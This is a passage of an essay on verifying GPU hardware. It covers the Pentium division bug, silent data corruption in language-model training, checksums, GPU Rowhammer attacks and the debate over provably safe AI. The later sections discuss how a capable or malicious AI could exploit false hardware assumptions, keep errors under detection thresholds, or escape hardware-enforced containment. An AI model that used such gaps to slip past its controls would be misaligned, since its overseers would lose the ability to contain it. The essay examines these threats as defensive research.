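Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, went further on the software side by verifying an application, its device drivers, a compiler and a RISC-V processor as a single mathematical object. According to *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, a talk about the same project by Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter (2020), the verified software also worked with mainstream hardware, and the verified hardware worked with mainstream software.

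Erbsen and colleagues wanted to exclude errors that arise between layers. For example, a compiler's developers might assume that the processor stops with an error if a program loads from a misaligned address, while the processor's designers assume that no program will ever do so. The compiler and the processor could each pass all their own tests. A proof that covers both has to use one definition of the load instruction, so it can't succeed until the two teams agree on that definition.

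CakeML's published correctness theorem assumed several things about how the compiled program is laid out in memory, and the assumptions about pointer alignment contradicted each other. No machine could satisfy them, so the theorem applied to no machine, although its proof was valid. No test of the compiler could have revealed the error, because the compiled programs could still run correctly. Lööw and colleagues found the contradiction only when they tried to prove that Silver meets the assumptions, and it was easy to fix.

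Operator contracts carry the same risk. If no GPU can satisfy a contract, theorems that depend on it may be valid yet apply to no real computation. TorchLean's requirement that a GPU reproduce the exact bits of every NaN is a partial example. A verified implementation, even a slow one, rules out this problem by showing that the contract can be satisfied.

When Lööw and colleagues first tried to run programs on Silver, the programs stopped unexpectedly because the memory layout and startup code were slightly wrong. The proof had not ruled out these failures because the compiler's theorem allowed a program to give up with an out-of-memory error.

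The main benefit of Mangrove's proof is that it rules out design errors that depend on timing. The core may have many requests pending at once, and a fault might appear only when their answers arrive in one rare order. Lee's proof covers every order, for programs of any length, while tests cover only some. Chip makers also use automatic tools to search for such faults. Lee cites reports that Arm checks its processors this way, by adding assertions about individual instructions to the design. Lee considers it still unclear how these assertions combine into a guarantee about whole programs.

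### Cheaper proofs and secret designs

Full hardware proofs have been rare because they take so much work. For Mangrove, generative AI wrote the proof scripts for the guarantee about race-free programs and for many smaller circuits. It also wrote most of the link to the verified compiler. Lee wrote the specifications by hand and corrected them when the AI pointed out errors that made the proof impossible.

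Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that writing proofs is an ideal task for language models because the proof checker rejects every invalid attempt. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how quickly the effort required has fallen. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

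The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) cover 239 entry points, according to RBC-Ukraine's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. That averages about 750,000 lines per entry point. Claude turned existing random tests into specifications and then proved that the code can't crash under the stated conditions. One bug it found, in an image decoder, required an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, so random testing had little chance of finding it.

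These proofs cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs in a model of Linux, and not crashing is a much weaker property than producing correct output. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) comes closer to a GPU proof. It uses AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel that runs on several processor cores at once, against a formal model of RISC-V and its devices. The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model.

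Even when a proof takes little work to produce, someone still has to read what it proves. One of the xv6 theorems describes what can appear on the screen when a user types certain simple commands, and its statement depends on 630 definitions that fill 4,627 lines. If one of those definitions is wrong, the proof checker will accept a theorem that doesn't mean what its readers think. Language models can help with the reading, but the proof checker won't catch their misreadings the way it catches errors in their proofs.

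All these projects also had access to what they were verifying. RISC-V has a public definition, and Lee had every line of Mangrove. Without SASS's full definition and the RTL, outsiders can't even state the theorem that an NVIDIA GPU follows its instruction set, however little work the proof would take.

Outsiders can still reconstruct some of the chip's behaviour. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used carefully designed tests to work out how NVIDIA GPUs multiply matrices, and they can repeat those multiplications exactly on a CPU. Such a model could supply the arithmetic for a proof like Lee's. But the resulting theorem would be about a different GPU that uses NVIDIA's arithmetic, and the only evidence linking it to NVIDIA's own chip would be test results.

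As long as hardware designs stay secret, cheaper proofs will mostly help with the layers above them. LARK's low cost per proof suggests verifying kernels in PTX could become routine, which would move the trust boundary down to the instruction set but no further.

NVIDIA could move it further by proving its RTL correct against a definition of SASS and publishing the definition, while keeping the RTL and the proof private. Outsiders could then verify compiled kernels against an official definition. They would have to trust NVIDIA's claim that the proof exists and covers the chip they bought, unless NVIDIA let an independent auditor see the RTL and run the proof checker.

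## Arithmetic bugs and defective chips: what trusting the vendor involves

If NVIDIA proved its RTL correct and let an auditor check the proof, buyers would still have to trust the individual chips they receive. Trusting a vendor means trusting that the design is right, that the foundry made the chip as designed, and that the chip still works. A design error affects every chip of a model in the same way, but defects and wear affect individual chips, often only for certain inputs, and studying the design doesn't reveal them.

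### One wrong quotient on every Pentium

In October 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that three Pentium computers got 1/824633702441 wrong, while his older computers got it right. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the faulty circuit from the chip, Intel had already found the bug in its own tests that May and quietly corrected it in later chips. Intel called the problem "extremely minor", but after weeks of bad publicity it replaced the faulty chips, which cost $475 million.

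The Pentium divides much as people do long division by hand, but in base 4 and with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At each step it looks up the next digit in a table, subtracts that digit times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies the new remainder by 4. The negative digits let a later step correct for a digit that was slightly too large. The leading bits of the remainder and the divisor select one of the table's 2,048 cells. Five of those cells contained 0 when they should have contained 2.

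Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, gives the example of 4195835 divided by 3145727, which hits one of these cells. After scaling by powers of two, the dividend is about 1.000365 and the divisor is just under 1.5.

1. The first eight digits are 1, then −1 six times, then 2. All of them are correct.
2. The remainder is now about 3.943, so the ninth digit should be 2. The table gives 0.
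3. The chip therefore subtracts nothing and multiplies by 4, which gives about 15.77. The remainder can only range from −8 to 8, so it wraps around to about −0.23, which is 16 too low.
4. The division continues normally from this wrong remainder.

*Undocumented Corner* gives the Pentium's answer as 1.333739068902. The correct quotient is about 1.333820449. Multiplying the wrong quotient by 3145727 gives 4195579, which is 256 less than the number Coe started with. The relative error is about 6 × 10^-5, or roughly a thousand times the unit roundoff of 32-bit arithmetic.

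Only about one in nine billion random divisions reaches a missing cell, so ordinary testing could easily miss the bug. Any proof that assumed correctly rounded division had a false premise on every affected Pentium.

People still disagree about the cause. Intel blamed a script that left out some entries when it transferred the table to the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* argues that the designers used the wrong formula for the table's upper boundary, because 16 cells are missing in a pattern that fits this mistake (11 of them have no effect). Robert Colwell, an architect of the next Pentium, wrote that engineers had a faulty proof that they could safely shrink the table, and that the testers relied on this proof. According to the article, this story is doubtful because the earlier processor that the table supposedly came from had no such table.

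### Proving a circuit equal to a C program

Chip makers have examined floating-point units more carefully since then. Wang and Zhu report in *Formal Verification on Deep Learning Instructions of GPU* that Intel and AMD use theorem provers to verify division and other operations. They cite work on the AMD K7's divider and the Intel Pentium 4's multiplier.

Wang and Zhu, engineers at AMD, used a more automatic method for a GPU's deep-learning instructions. They wrote a reference model, a C program that computes what each instruction should return. A commercial tool then tries to prove that the RTL and the C program give identical outputs for every permitted input.

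Their simplified example is an instruction that computes A1 × B1 + A2 × B2 + C, where C has 32 bits and the other inputs have 16. This makes 2^96 possible inputs, so simulation can cover only a tiny fraction. The proof is also too hard for the tool to do in one piece, so the engineers divide it up:

1. They treat inputs that include infinity or NaN separately, which leaves the ordinary numbers.
2. They prove that the RTL and the C program agree on the products, then assume this in the rest of the proof.
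3. They do the same for the sum of the products and C.
4. The proof about the sum is still too hard, so they split it into 22 cases, according to how the exponents in the two versions differ. The tool proves 21 of them.
5. They split the last case according to which term has the largest exponent, and the tool proves the rest.

Steps 2 and 3 are assume-guarantee contracts within a single instruction. For AMD's real floating-point instruction, the proof ran in 30 parallel threads, and the slowest took 82 minutes.

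A proof of this kind would have exposed the Pentium's missing table entries, because it covers every input. But it doesn't show that the C program is right. No standard covers matrix instructions, so for them the C program effectively becomes the definition. AMD's MI100 and MI210 round the sums in these instructions differently, and each could be proved correct against a C program that matches it.

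Even where a standard exists, the reference model can contain bugs. In *End-to-End Framework for Novel Datatype Arithmetic Verification*, Lou, Ji and colleagues applied the same method to a 16-bit floating-point unit for an Amazon accelerator. Their C model builds on SoftFloat, an open-source library that follows IEEE 754. The tool found 11 bugs across the RTL and the C model. Lou and colleagues also ran whole neural networks with the C model's arithmetic, and accuracy stayed within 0.1% of PyTorch's. This is good evidence that the arithmetic suits neural networks, but weak evidence about how it handles rare inputs.

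Outsiders can inspect almost none of this work. Wang and Zhu omit the instruction names for confidentiality and note that none of their examples is a real design. They publish neither the RTL nor the full C model, so readers can't tell exactly what AMD has proved. Publishing only the C model would spare researchers most of the reverse engineering and reveal much less about the circuit than publishing the RTL would.

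### Chips that go wrong without an error signal

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result and nothing reports an error. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes an early case in which a defective CPU caused rows to go missing from a database. Meta (2025) estimates that such faults now affect about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for random bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays.

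Large training runs encounter these faults regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini, and Meta's report of six interruptions from these faults in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs.

The most detailed figures come from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. That rate is equivalent to one incident in about 220 years on a single GPU, or one every eight days in a run on 10,000 GPUs. Only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so Meta's count of interruptions probably misses most of the faults.

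Many of these chips worked properly when they were new. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggests that long periods of heavy computation change the electrical resistance of the circuits.

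A fault can affect only some of a chip's arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication on four of the GPUs in several number formats. All four gave correct results for 16-bit inputs on the tensor cores, but three made errors in 32-bit arithmetic on the ordinary units. Lei and colleagues found the opposite on another GPU, where one of the matrix units gave wrong results while the ordinary arithmetic units beside it handled the same inputs correctly.

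Some faults also depend on the size of the numbers, and most are intermittent. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the computation that had revealed the faults, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others only once in 100 million runs. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts all looked normal.

### Effects on the trained model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 defective machines from a cloud provider and trained the same model on each one and on a healthy machine. They fixed the order of every operation, so any difference had to come from the hardware. In a single training step, the errors changed the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) by at most 5.1% of its size. The training loss, which measures the model's prediction error, was almost the same on all the machines, but the weights gradually grew more different.

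The drift usually did little harm. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to answer multiple-choice questions, and most of the defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Those models' answers differed from the healthy machine's no more than they would have if the training data had been reordered. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of a task, and the model's accuracy fell to zero, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine.

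A fault's immediate effect doesn't reliably predict its lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits while training two small language models. The worst lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers attention uses to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token. These errors hardly affected the loss at the time. Errors in other parts of the network caused larger jumps in the loss, but their effects faded as training continued.

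A model running on a defective chip can give wrong answers to thousands of users. Meta warns that such errors can also bypass privacy or integrity policies.

### What the two kinds of proof say about a broken chip

Neither position can rule out these faults by proof. Lee's theorem about Mangrove describes the netlist, so it remains true but doesn't apply to a chip whose damaged adder means it no longer implements that netlist.

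A defective chip makes an operator contract false. A robustness certificate might allow a rounding error of 10^-4 in each score, but no useful bound can allow for errors as large as those from one faulty GPU in Lei and colleagues' study. For one entry of a matrix product, the GPU should have returned −8.58 × 10^20, but it sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

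One could instead prove that a system tolerates faults, for example that a majority vote among three copies gives the right answer if at most one copy is wrong. The proof would depend on the assumption that two copies never fail together in the same way, which only measurements can support.

A detailed hardware model can still help engineers estimate the effects of defects. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulates faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU and records which output bits change. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) uses RTL simulation to study how thousands of permanent defects would affect language-model training. Such results show which faults a detector should look for, but they can't show that a particular chip is free of them.

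### Screening and repeating the work

Operators of large clusters regularly test their machines. Meta runs one set of tests on its whole fleet during maintenance, every 45 to 60 days. It also runs shorter tests alongside normal work, which cover the fleet within days, and uses a third tool to look for suspicious patterns in software crashes.

Screening misses many faults, because a test reveals a fault only if it uses the right operation and the right numbers. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. The vendor's diagnostic tests detected two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined. All eight had passed strict tests before training, so their faults were harder to detect than usual. Another GPU passed every test after a restart, but the same memory fault came back a month later.

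Repeating the real computation is more reliable, because it uses the numbers that may trigger the fault. If a healthy GPU always returns the same bits for the same inputs, any difference between two runs reveals an error. A repeat on the same GPU catches intermittent faults, and a repeat on a second GPU also catches a fault that gives the same wrong answer every time. Neither repeat would have caught the Pentium bug, since all of Nicely's Pentiums had it.

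Running everything twice would double the computation, but training already repeats some of its work. To save memory, many systems discard intermediate results and recompute them later. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses this second computation to check the first. Lei and colleagues do the same by comparing short fingerprints of the two results, and found 12 of their 18 incidents this way. Xia and colleagues recompute only the queries and keys and monitor the rest of the network for unusual jumps, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

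Zheng and colleagues wait until something looks wrong, then split the cluster into two copies of the training run, give both the same data, and trace the first difference between them to a single GPU. The method has dealt with 40 incidents at ByteDance. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also wait for a sign of trouble, and repeat the latest training step when a weight update looks harmful.

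### A checksum for a matrix product

For matrix multiplication there is a much cheaper check. Suppose the chip should compute

| A | B | C = A × B |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | 43  50 |

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which must equal the row sums of C. They do, since 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93. If a faulty chip returns 23 instead of 22, the first row adds up to 42 and the check fails.

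The same method works for columns. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by B gives 62 and 72. With the faulty entry, the columns of C add up to 62 and 73. The error must therefore be in the first row and the second column, and subtracting 1 corrects it. Several errors can cancel out and go undetected. Multiplying the entries by random numbers before adding them makes this unlikely.

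Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications, while the row check takes about 67 million. The check is small enough to run on a separate processor, where a fault in the GPU can't affect it.

Defenders of contracts can answer the problem of broken chips with such checks. A checksum tests the result, so it doesn't matter whether an error comes from the design, the foundry, wear or a stray particle. A proof about the RTL offers no such protection once the chip is in use. Coe's calculation exposed the Pentium's design error this way, by multiplying the quotient by the divisor on the faulty chip itself. It required no second computer or knowledge of the circuit. By comparing repeated results, Lei and colleagues even caught a software bug, in which a kernel wrote outside its array.

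### Errors that hide in the rounding

The example used whole numbers, so the two sums had to match exactly. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding can make them differ even on a working chip, so the check needs a tolerance and will miss any error smaller than that.

Ma and colleagues tested a version for 32-bit arithmetic that raises an alarm only if a row's two sums differ by more than

n × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖,

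where ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and ‖B‖ is the same for B. Suppose n is 4,096 and every entry of both matrices is 1. Every entry of the product should then be 4,096, and both norms are also 4,096. Since n × u is 2^-12, the tolerance is 4,096. A chip could return 0 for an entry that should be 4,096, and the check would still pass. The dot-product contract allows an error of only about 1 in that entry, so a passed checksum falls far short of showing that the contract holds.

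Ma and colleagues found that the check raised few or no alarms on most of the machines known to be defective. They suggest that many errors were smaller than the tolerance or occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The check also slowed the machines, which could have hidden any faults that appear only under full load. In bfloat16, the usual format for training, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

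Lei and colleagues made the check much more sensitive by computing the checksums from the tensor cores' 32-bit totals, before the final rounding to bfloat16. When they injected errors as large as the typical rounding difference between these checksums, their system caught 98% of them. A checksum of the rounded results caught as many only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. With all its checks on, the system slowed training by at most 2.6%. In production, ByteDance checks only a sample of the matrix products, which slows training by 0.86%.

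This system adapts its tolerance to the differences seen earlier in the run rather than using a proved error bound. When a checksum exceeds the tolerance, the system recomputes the suspicious part and compares the bits. This prevents false alarms, but an error below the tolerance never triggers the comparison. One of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined made errors smaller than 0.001, which later operations can easily absorb.

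Repeating the computation exactly on a second chip would catch even these errors, but it would double the amount of computation. All these detection rates are for accidental faults or randomly injected errors. An attacker who can flip bits deliberately could try to keep every error below the tolerance.

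## Provably compliant hardware: the argument from a capable adversary

A check that catches 98% of a worn-out GPU's errors is useful because those errors aren't chosen to evade it, but an attacker can search for the errors that the check misses. Some AI safety researchers expect future AI systems to search better than any human attacker, and they conclude that only a mathematical proof that includes the hardware can protect against such systems.

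### GPUs that refuse unproved programs

The best-known proposal of this kind is Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023). It starts from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy some specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the program's author, which could even be a hostile AI. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for ordinary mathematics that is only 300 lines of Python.

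A software check is useless if someone can switch it off, so proponents of provably compliant hardware want the check built into the hardware. Such hardware verifies that an action meets a formal specification before carrying it out. A GPU built this way would be physically unable to run a program without a valid proof that it meets the specification. Proponents call this kind of rule a provable contract. Unlike an operator contract, which describes what a chip does, a provable contract makes the chip enforce a condition on whoever uses it.

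The condition could include more than a proof. A program might have an expiry date or run only in permitted places, which would require a trustworthy clock or GPS receiver. A GPU might need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so that a regulator could stop it by withholding them.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect most approved programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover the algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. This would make the rounding problems of neural networks much less important but the hardware more so, since the whole scheme fails if one harmful program gets past the check.

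### Why an adversary changes the argument

They base their case for proof on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that because a computer has finitely many states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A powerful AI may find that way, and will use it if it is malicious.

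The theorem concerns whether a proof exists, so a system may still be safe even if nobody has yet proved it safe. The theorem also applies only to the system the axioms describe. If the axioms describe the chip incorrectly, the chip can violate a property that has a valid proof. An attacker facing a proved system will therefore look for a false axiom.

A rare fault is enough for such an attacker. Random divisions almost never triggered the Pentium bug, but anyone who had read Coe's example could trigger it on the first try. Robustness certificates have the same weakness, as Murray showed with altered networks.

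*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a formula that suits accidental errors. If the model behind a proof is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 10^-9 and a million steps, this is 99.9%. But an adversary who knows where the model is wrong can steer the system into those cases, so the error rate measured on ordinary inputs is no longer a valid value for ε.

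Omohundro makes a similar point in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, his 2024 post with Goldhaber on the forum LessWrong. Engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but those models fail if someone has tampered with the steel during manufacture. An adversary may be able to influence "a deeper level of physics" than the one in the proof.

Another participant applied this to rounding. For a large language model, worst-case intervals become so wide that a useful guarantee has to assume nobody controls the rounding errors. Someone who did control them, for example by choosing the order of each sum, could influence the model to a dangerous extent. Attacks have succeeded within TAO's deterministic error bounds, which supports the concern.

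Omohundro replied that there are better methods than simple intervals. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. A method that tracks how the two terms are related avoids this. Omohundro would not try to bound the network anyway, but would require it to produce a simpler program with a safety proof. Without that proof, Omohundro argued, the network should not act in a dangerous setting. The other participant thought such a system would be far too weak to compete with ordinary AI.

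Whether rounding is adversarial depends on who runs the GPU. A hospital that runs its own machines and chooses its own kernels can reasonably assume that nobody picks the order of additions to cause harm, but a customer who distrusts the provider can't assume this.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

Almost every proof about software assumes that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. An adversary can violate this assumption with an attack called Rowhammer. DRAM, the main memory of computers and GPUs, stores bits as electric charge in closely packed rows of cells, with one bit per cell. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row makes charge leak in the neighbouring rows, which can flip their bits. A program can thus alter data that it has no permission to access. Researchers have known of Rowhammer on ordinary computers for more than a decade.

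*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU. The attack reduced the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80%. The Hacker News (2025) reports a fall from 80% to less than 1%. The attack needed very few errors. *GPUHammer* found at most eight flipped bits across four banks of memory on an A6000, a workstation GPU.

A single bit can matter this much because floating-point numbers store their scale in an exponent. In half precision, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768, which is a larger change than any useful allowance for rounding error would cover.

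NVIDIA responded by recommending error correction, and noted that the risk depends on the memory device, the platform and its settings. Error correction stores a few extra bits with each small block of data. On these GPUs it can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change the block to another wrong value without reporting an error.

That was enough against the attacks known at the time. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) then tested four workstation GPUs with error correction off and flipped about 72,000 to 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first attack. Two flips fell in the same block in 387 cases, and three flips did in two cases.

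They could test only the A6000 with error correction switched on. In that test, they caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. They also showed that an ordinary user's program could still gain administrator rights.

Lin and colleagues informed NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance in August. OSG's security team passed the guidance on to research computing centres and warned that error correction alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update can't fully fix the problem (OSG, 2026). NVIDIA now recommends combining error correction with an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of the host computer's memory the GPU can reach. NVIDIA says proper isolation can block or greatly limit the takeover of the host, but Lin and colleagues already assume in their threat model that the IOMMU is on.

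The evidence so far concerns workstation cards. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), neither NVIDIA nor the researchers saw flipped bits in the stacked memory that data-centre GPUs use. But it also cites a report that the takeover might still work on the A100, a data-centre GPU with the same class of error correction. The researchers believe a complete fix requires new hardware.

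### How deep would the model have to go?

A proof down to the RTL, like Lee's proof about Mangrove, would not have ruled out Rowhammer. In the RTL, a stored value stays the same until the circuit changes it. NVIDIA's RTL could match its instruction set and the attack would still work, because charge leaks from the memory cells, an analogue effect that the RTL doesn't model. A proof of memory safety wouldn't help either, since the attacking program can keep to its own memory.

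Operator contracts also miss the attack. If a weight has changed from 0.5 to 32,768, a matrix multiplication with the new weight can still meet its error bound, because the bound limits only the difference between the result and the exact product of the current matrices. The user would have to check the weights separately, for example by comparing their hash with an earlier one, but the weights could still change between the check and the multiplication.

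Omohundro proposes to address Rowhammer by extending the formal model to include the electromagnetic and material physics of the memory chip. With that model, it might be possible to identify every dangerous pattern of memory accesses, and a verified translator could then rewrite programs so that they never produce one.

A formal model of an accelerator down to the silicon would have to cover a lot of variation. Lin and colleagues got about five times as many bit flips per gigabyte on the A5000 as on the A4000, although the two are from the same generation and use the same type of memory. The model would also need an upper bound on its error, since any mathematical description of a physical device is an approximation. Tegmark and Omohundro list this among their open problems.

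A still deeper model would face the same difficulty, so the regress ends with an assumption about the attacker rather than at a particular layer of the machine. Omohundro accepts that every formal security claim is relative to a class of attackers, although for the most critical infrastructure that class would include anything that obeys the laws of physics. Someone who rents time on a GPU can choose the memory accesses and affect the chip's temperature, but can't open the case. A proof against this attacker has to model whatever those accesses and that heat can change, but not tampering that requires opening the case.

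The adversary argument therefore doesn't single out the RTL as the right place to stop, and it doesn't eliminate contracts. Suppose a memory maker guaranteed that no bit flips if no row receives more than N accesses before the memory refreshes its neighbours. A memory controller could count the accesses and trigger a refresh in time, and a proof about the controller's RTL could show that no count exceeds N. According to The Next Web, the researchers want defences of this general kind in future GPU memory. The guarantee would still be a claim about physics, and it would have to hold for the weakest cell in any chip sold and for every pattern of accesses.

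### What the critics doubt

Critics of the programme object that a proof about symbols applies to a physical GPU only if the symbols describe it correctly. Suppose a buyer receives a chip with a valid proof that its design won't run uncertified programs. The buyer would still have to check that the wiring matches the design and that nobody has added a backdoor, which might mean taking the chip apart. A customer of an online AI service can't even see the machine. On this view, relying on proofs about deployed hardware would require constant physical inspection, and therefore much more trust than supporters suggest.

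Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this problem. They cite an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. They propose secure factories, chips designed for easy inspection, and sensors that erase the cryptographic keys when they detect tampering. The paper presents these as research challenges for others to take up. Defenders of the approach complain that critics focus on the most ambitious examples, such as proving that a piece of DNA is harmless, when a chip that works only in certain places needs a far simpler specification.

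In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a proof about a model of the world still leaves the problem of showing that the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection by arguing that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

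Rowhammer gives some support to both sides. Writing down the assumption that memory keeps its contents would not have made it true. But once researchers showed it was false, anyone with a written list of assumptions could have worked out which guarantees no longer held.

Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that nobody would soon prove useful bounds for the standard machine-learning methods, because GPUs are nondeterministic and number formats vary. Omohundro replied that a proof only needs a range that contains every possible result, and that the formats have precise definitions. The first point is right, since some bounds hold for any order of addition. The second is insufficient, because a format's definition doesn't specify how a tensor core adds the numbers.

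A second bet was about a mechanical lock proven impossible to pick, a project Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested. A supporter of their programme bet $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000 that such a lock would exist by the end of 2026. The supporter later put the chance below 10% because no relevant project had started. The absence of a project may be due more to a lack of interest than a lack of feasibility, but a lock is much simpler than a GPU.

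Even the digital part of a chip takes enormous effort to verify. One participant in the debate said that chip makers generally prove only smaller units correct and test the whole design with random simulation. One tool had needed seven and a half hours to verify a single division unit. Others replied that each proof has to succeed only once, that many can run in parallel, and that a proof about one component can serve as an assumption in the next. Mangrove supports this reply for a small GPU designed with the proof in mind. Both arguments concern digital logic, and better proofs of that logic would not address physical effects like Rowhammer.

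### What guaranteed-safe AI asks of the hardware

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, ask for less than *Provably safe systems* does. Their framework has a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. The model doesn't have to be complete, and its level of detail depends on the specification and the setting.

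"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A model that provably follows from the laws of physics reaches level 4, and one system may combine different levels. The paper describes proofs "all the way down to the physical level" as a complementary approach, motivated by attacks that exploit the hardware physics of formally verified systems. So the framework permits a silicon-level model but doesn't require one for every guarantee.

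The model must cover every effect that matters to the specification. One of the paper's examples is a data centre that runs programs for several customers and must resist security breaches. The model assumes that the customers are isolated from one another. Rowhammer can make that assumption false on a shared workstation GPU, and then the guarantee no longer applies to the real data centre. The operator could try to model the memory's physics, but giving each customer a separate GPU would be much easier. This would protect the customers from one another on the GPU, though untrusted code could still attack the host.

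Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest watching the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a safe backup if they appear. NVIDIA's advice to monitor memory errors fits this idea. A sudden rise in corrected errors may reveal a Rowhammer attack, but three bit flips that the memory wrongly "repairs" produce no warning.

### Errors in outputs and failures of access

A robustness certificate is a claim about a network's outputs, where errors have a size and a large enough margin can absorb them. A worst-case bound on rounding error holds even if an adversary chooses the order of the additions, because it assumes the worst rounding at every step. Bounds based on typical or random errors are not guaranteed to hold against such an adversary.

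Numerical error bounds are not enough to support claims about containment or access, such as that a GPU never runs an uncertified program or that one customer can never read another's data. Lin and colleagues' takeover works by corrupting page tables, which record the parts of memory that each program may use. One wrong bit in such a table can give a program access to someone else's memory. A tolerance of 10^-4 is meaningless for a single bit, and every matrix product on the GPU may stay within its error bound while the attacker uses the access.

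A contract about access has to guarantee that no program the attacker could run, even one that computes nothing useful, lets the attacker change or learn anything outside the program's permitted area. Proving this requires a model of the parts that enforce the boundary, such as the page tables, the memory controller and the unit that checks certificates, and of the physical effects through which a program could disturb them. The proof can ignore how a tensor core rounds, as long as the rounding affects only the program's own results.
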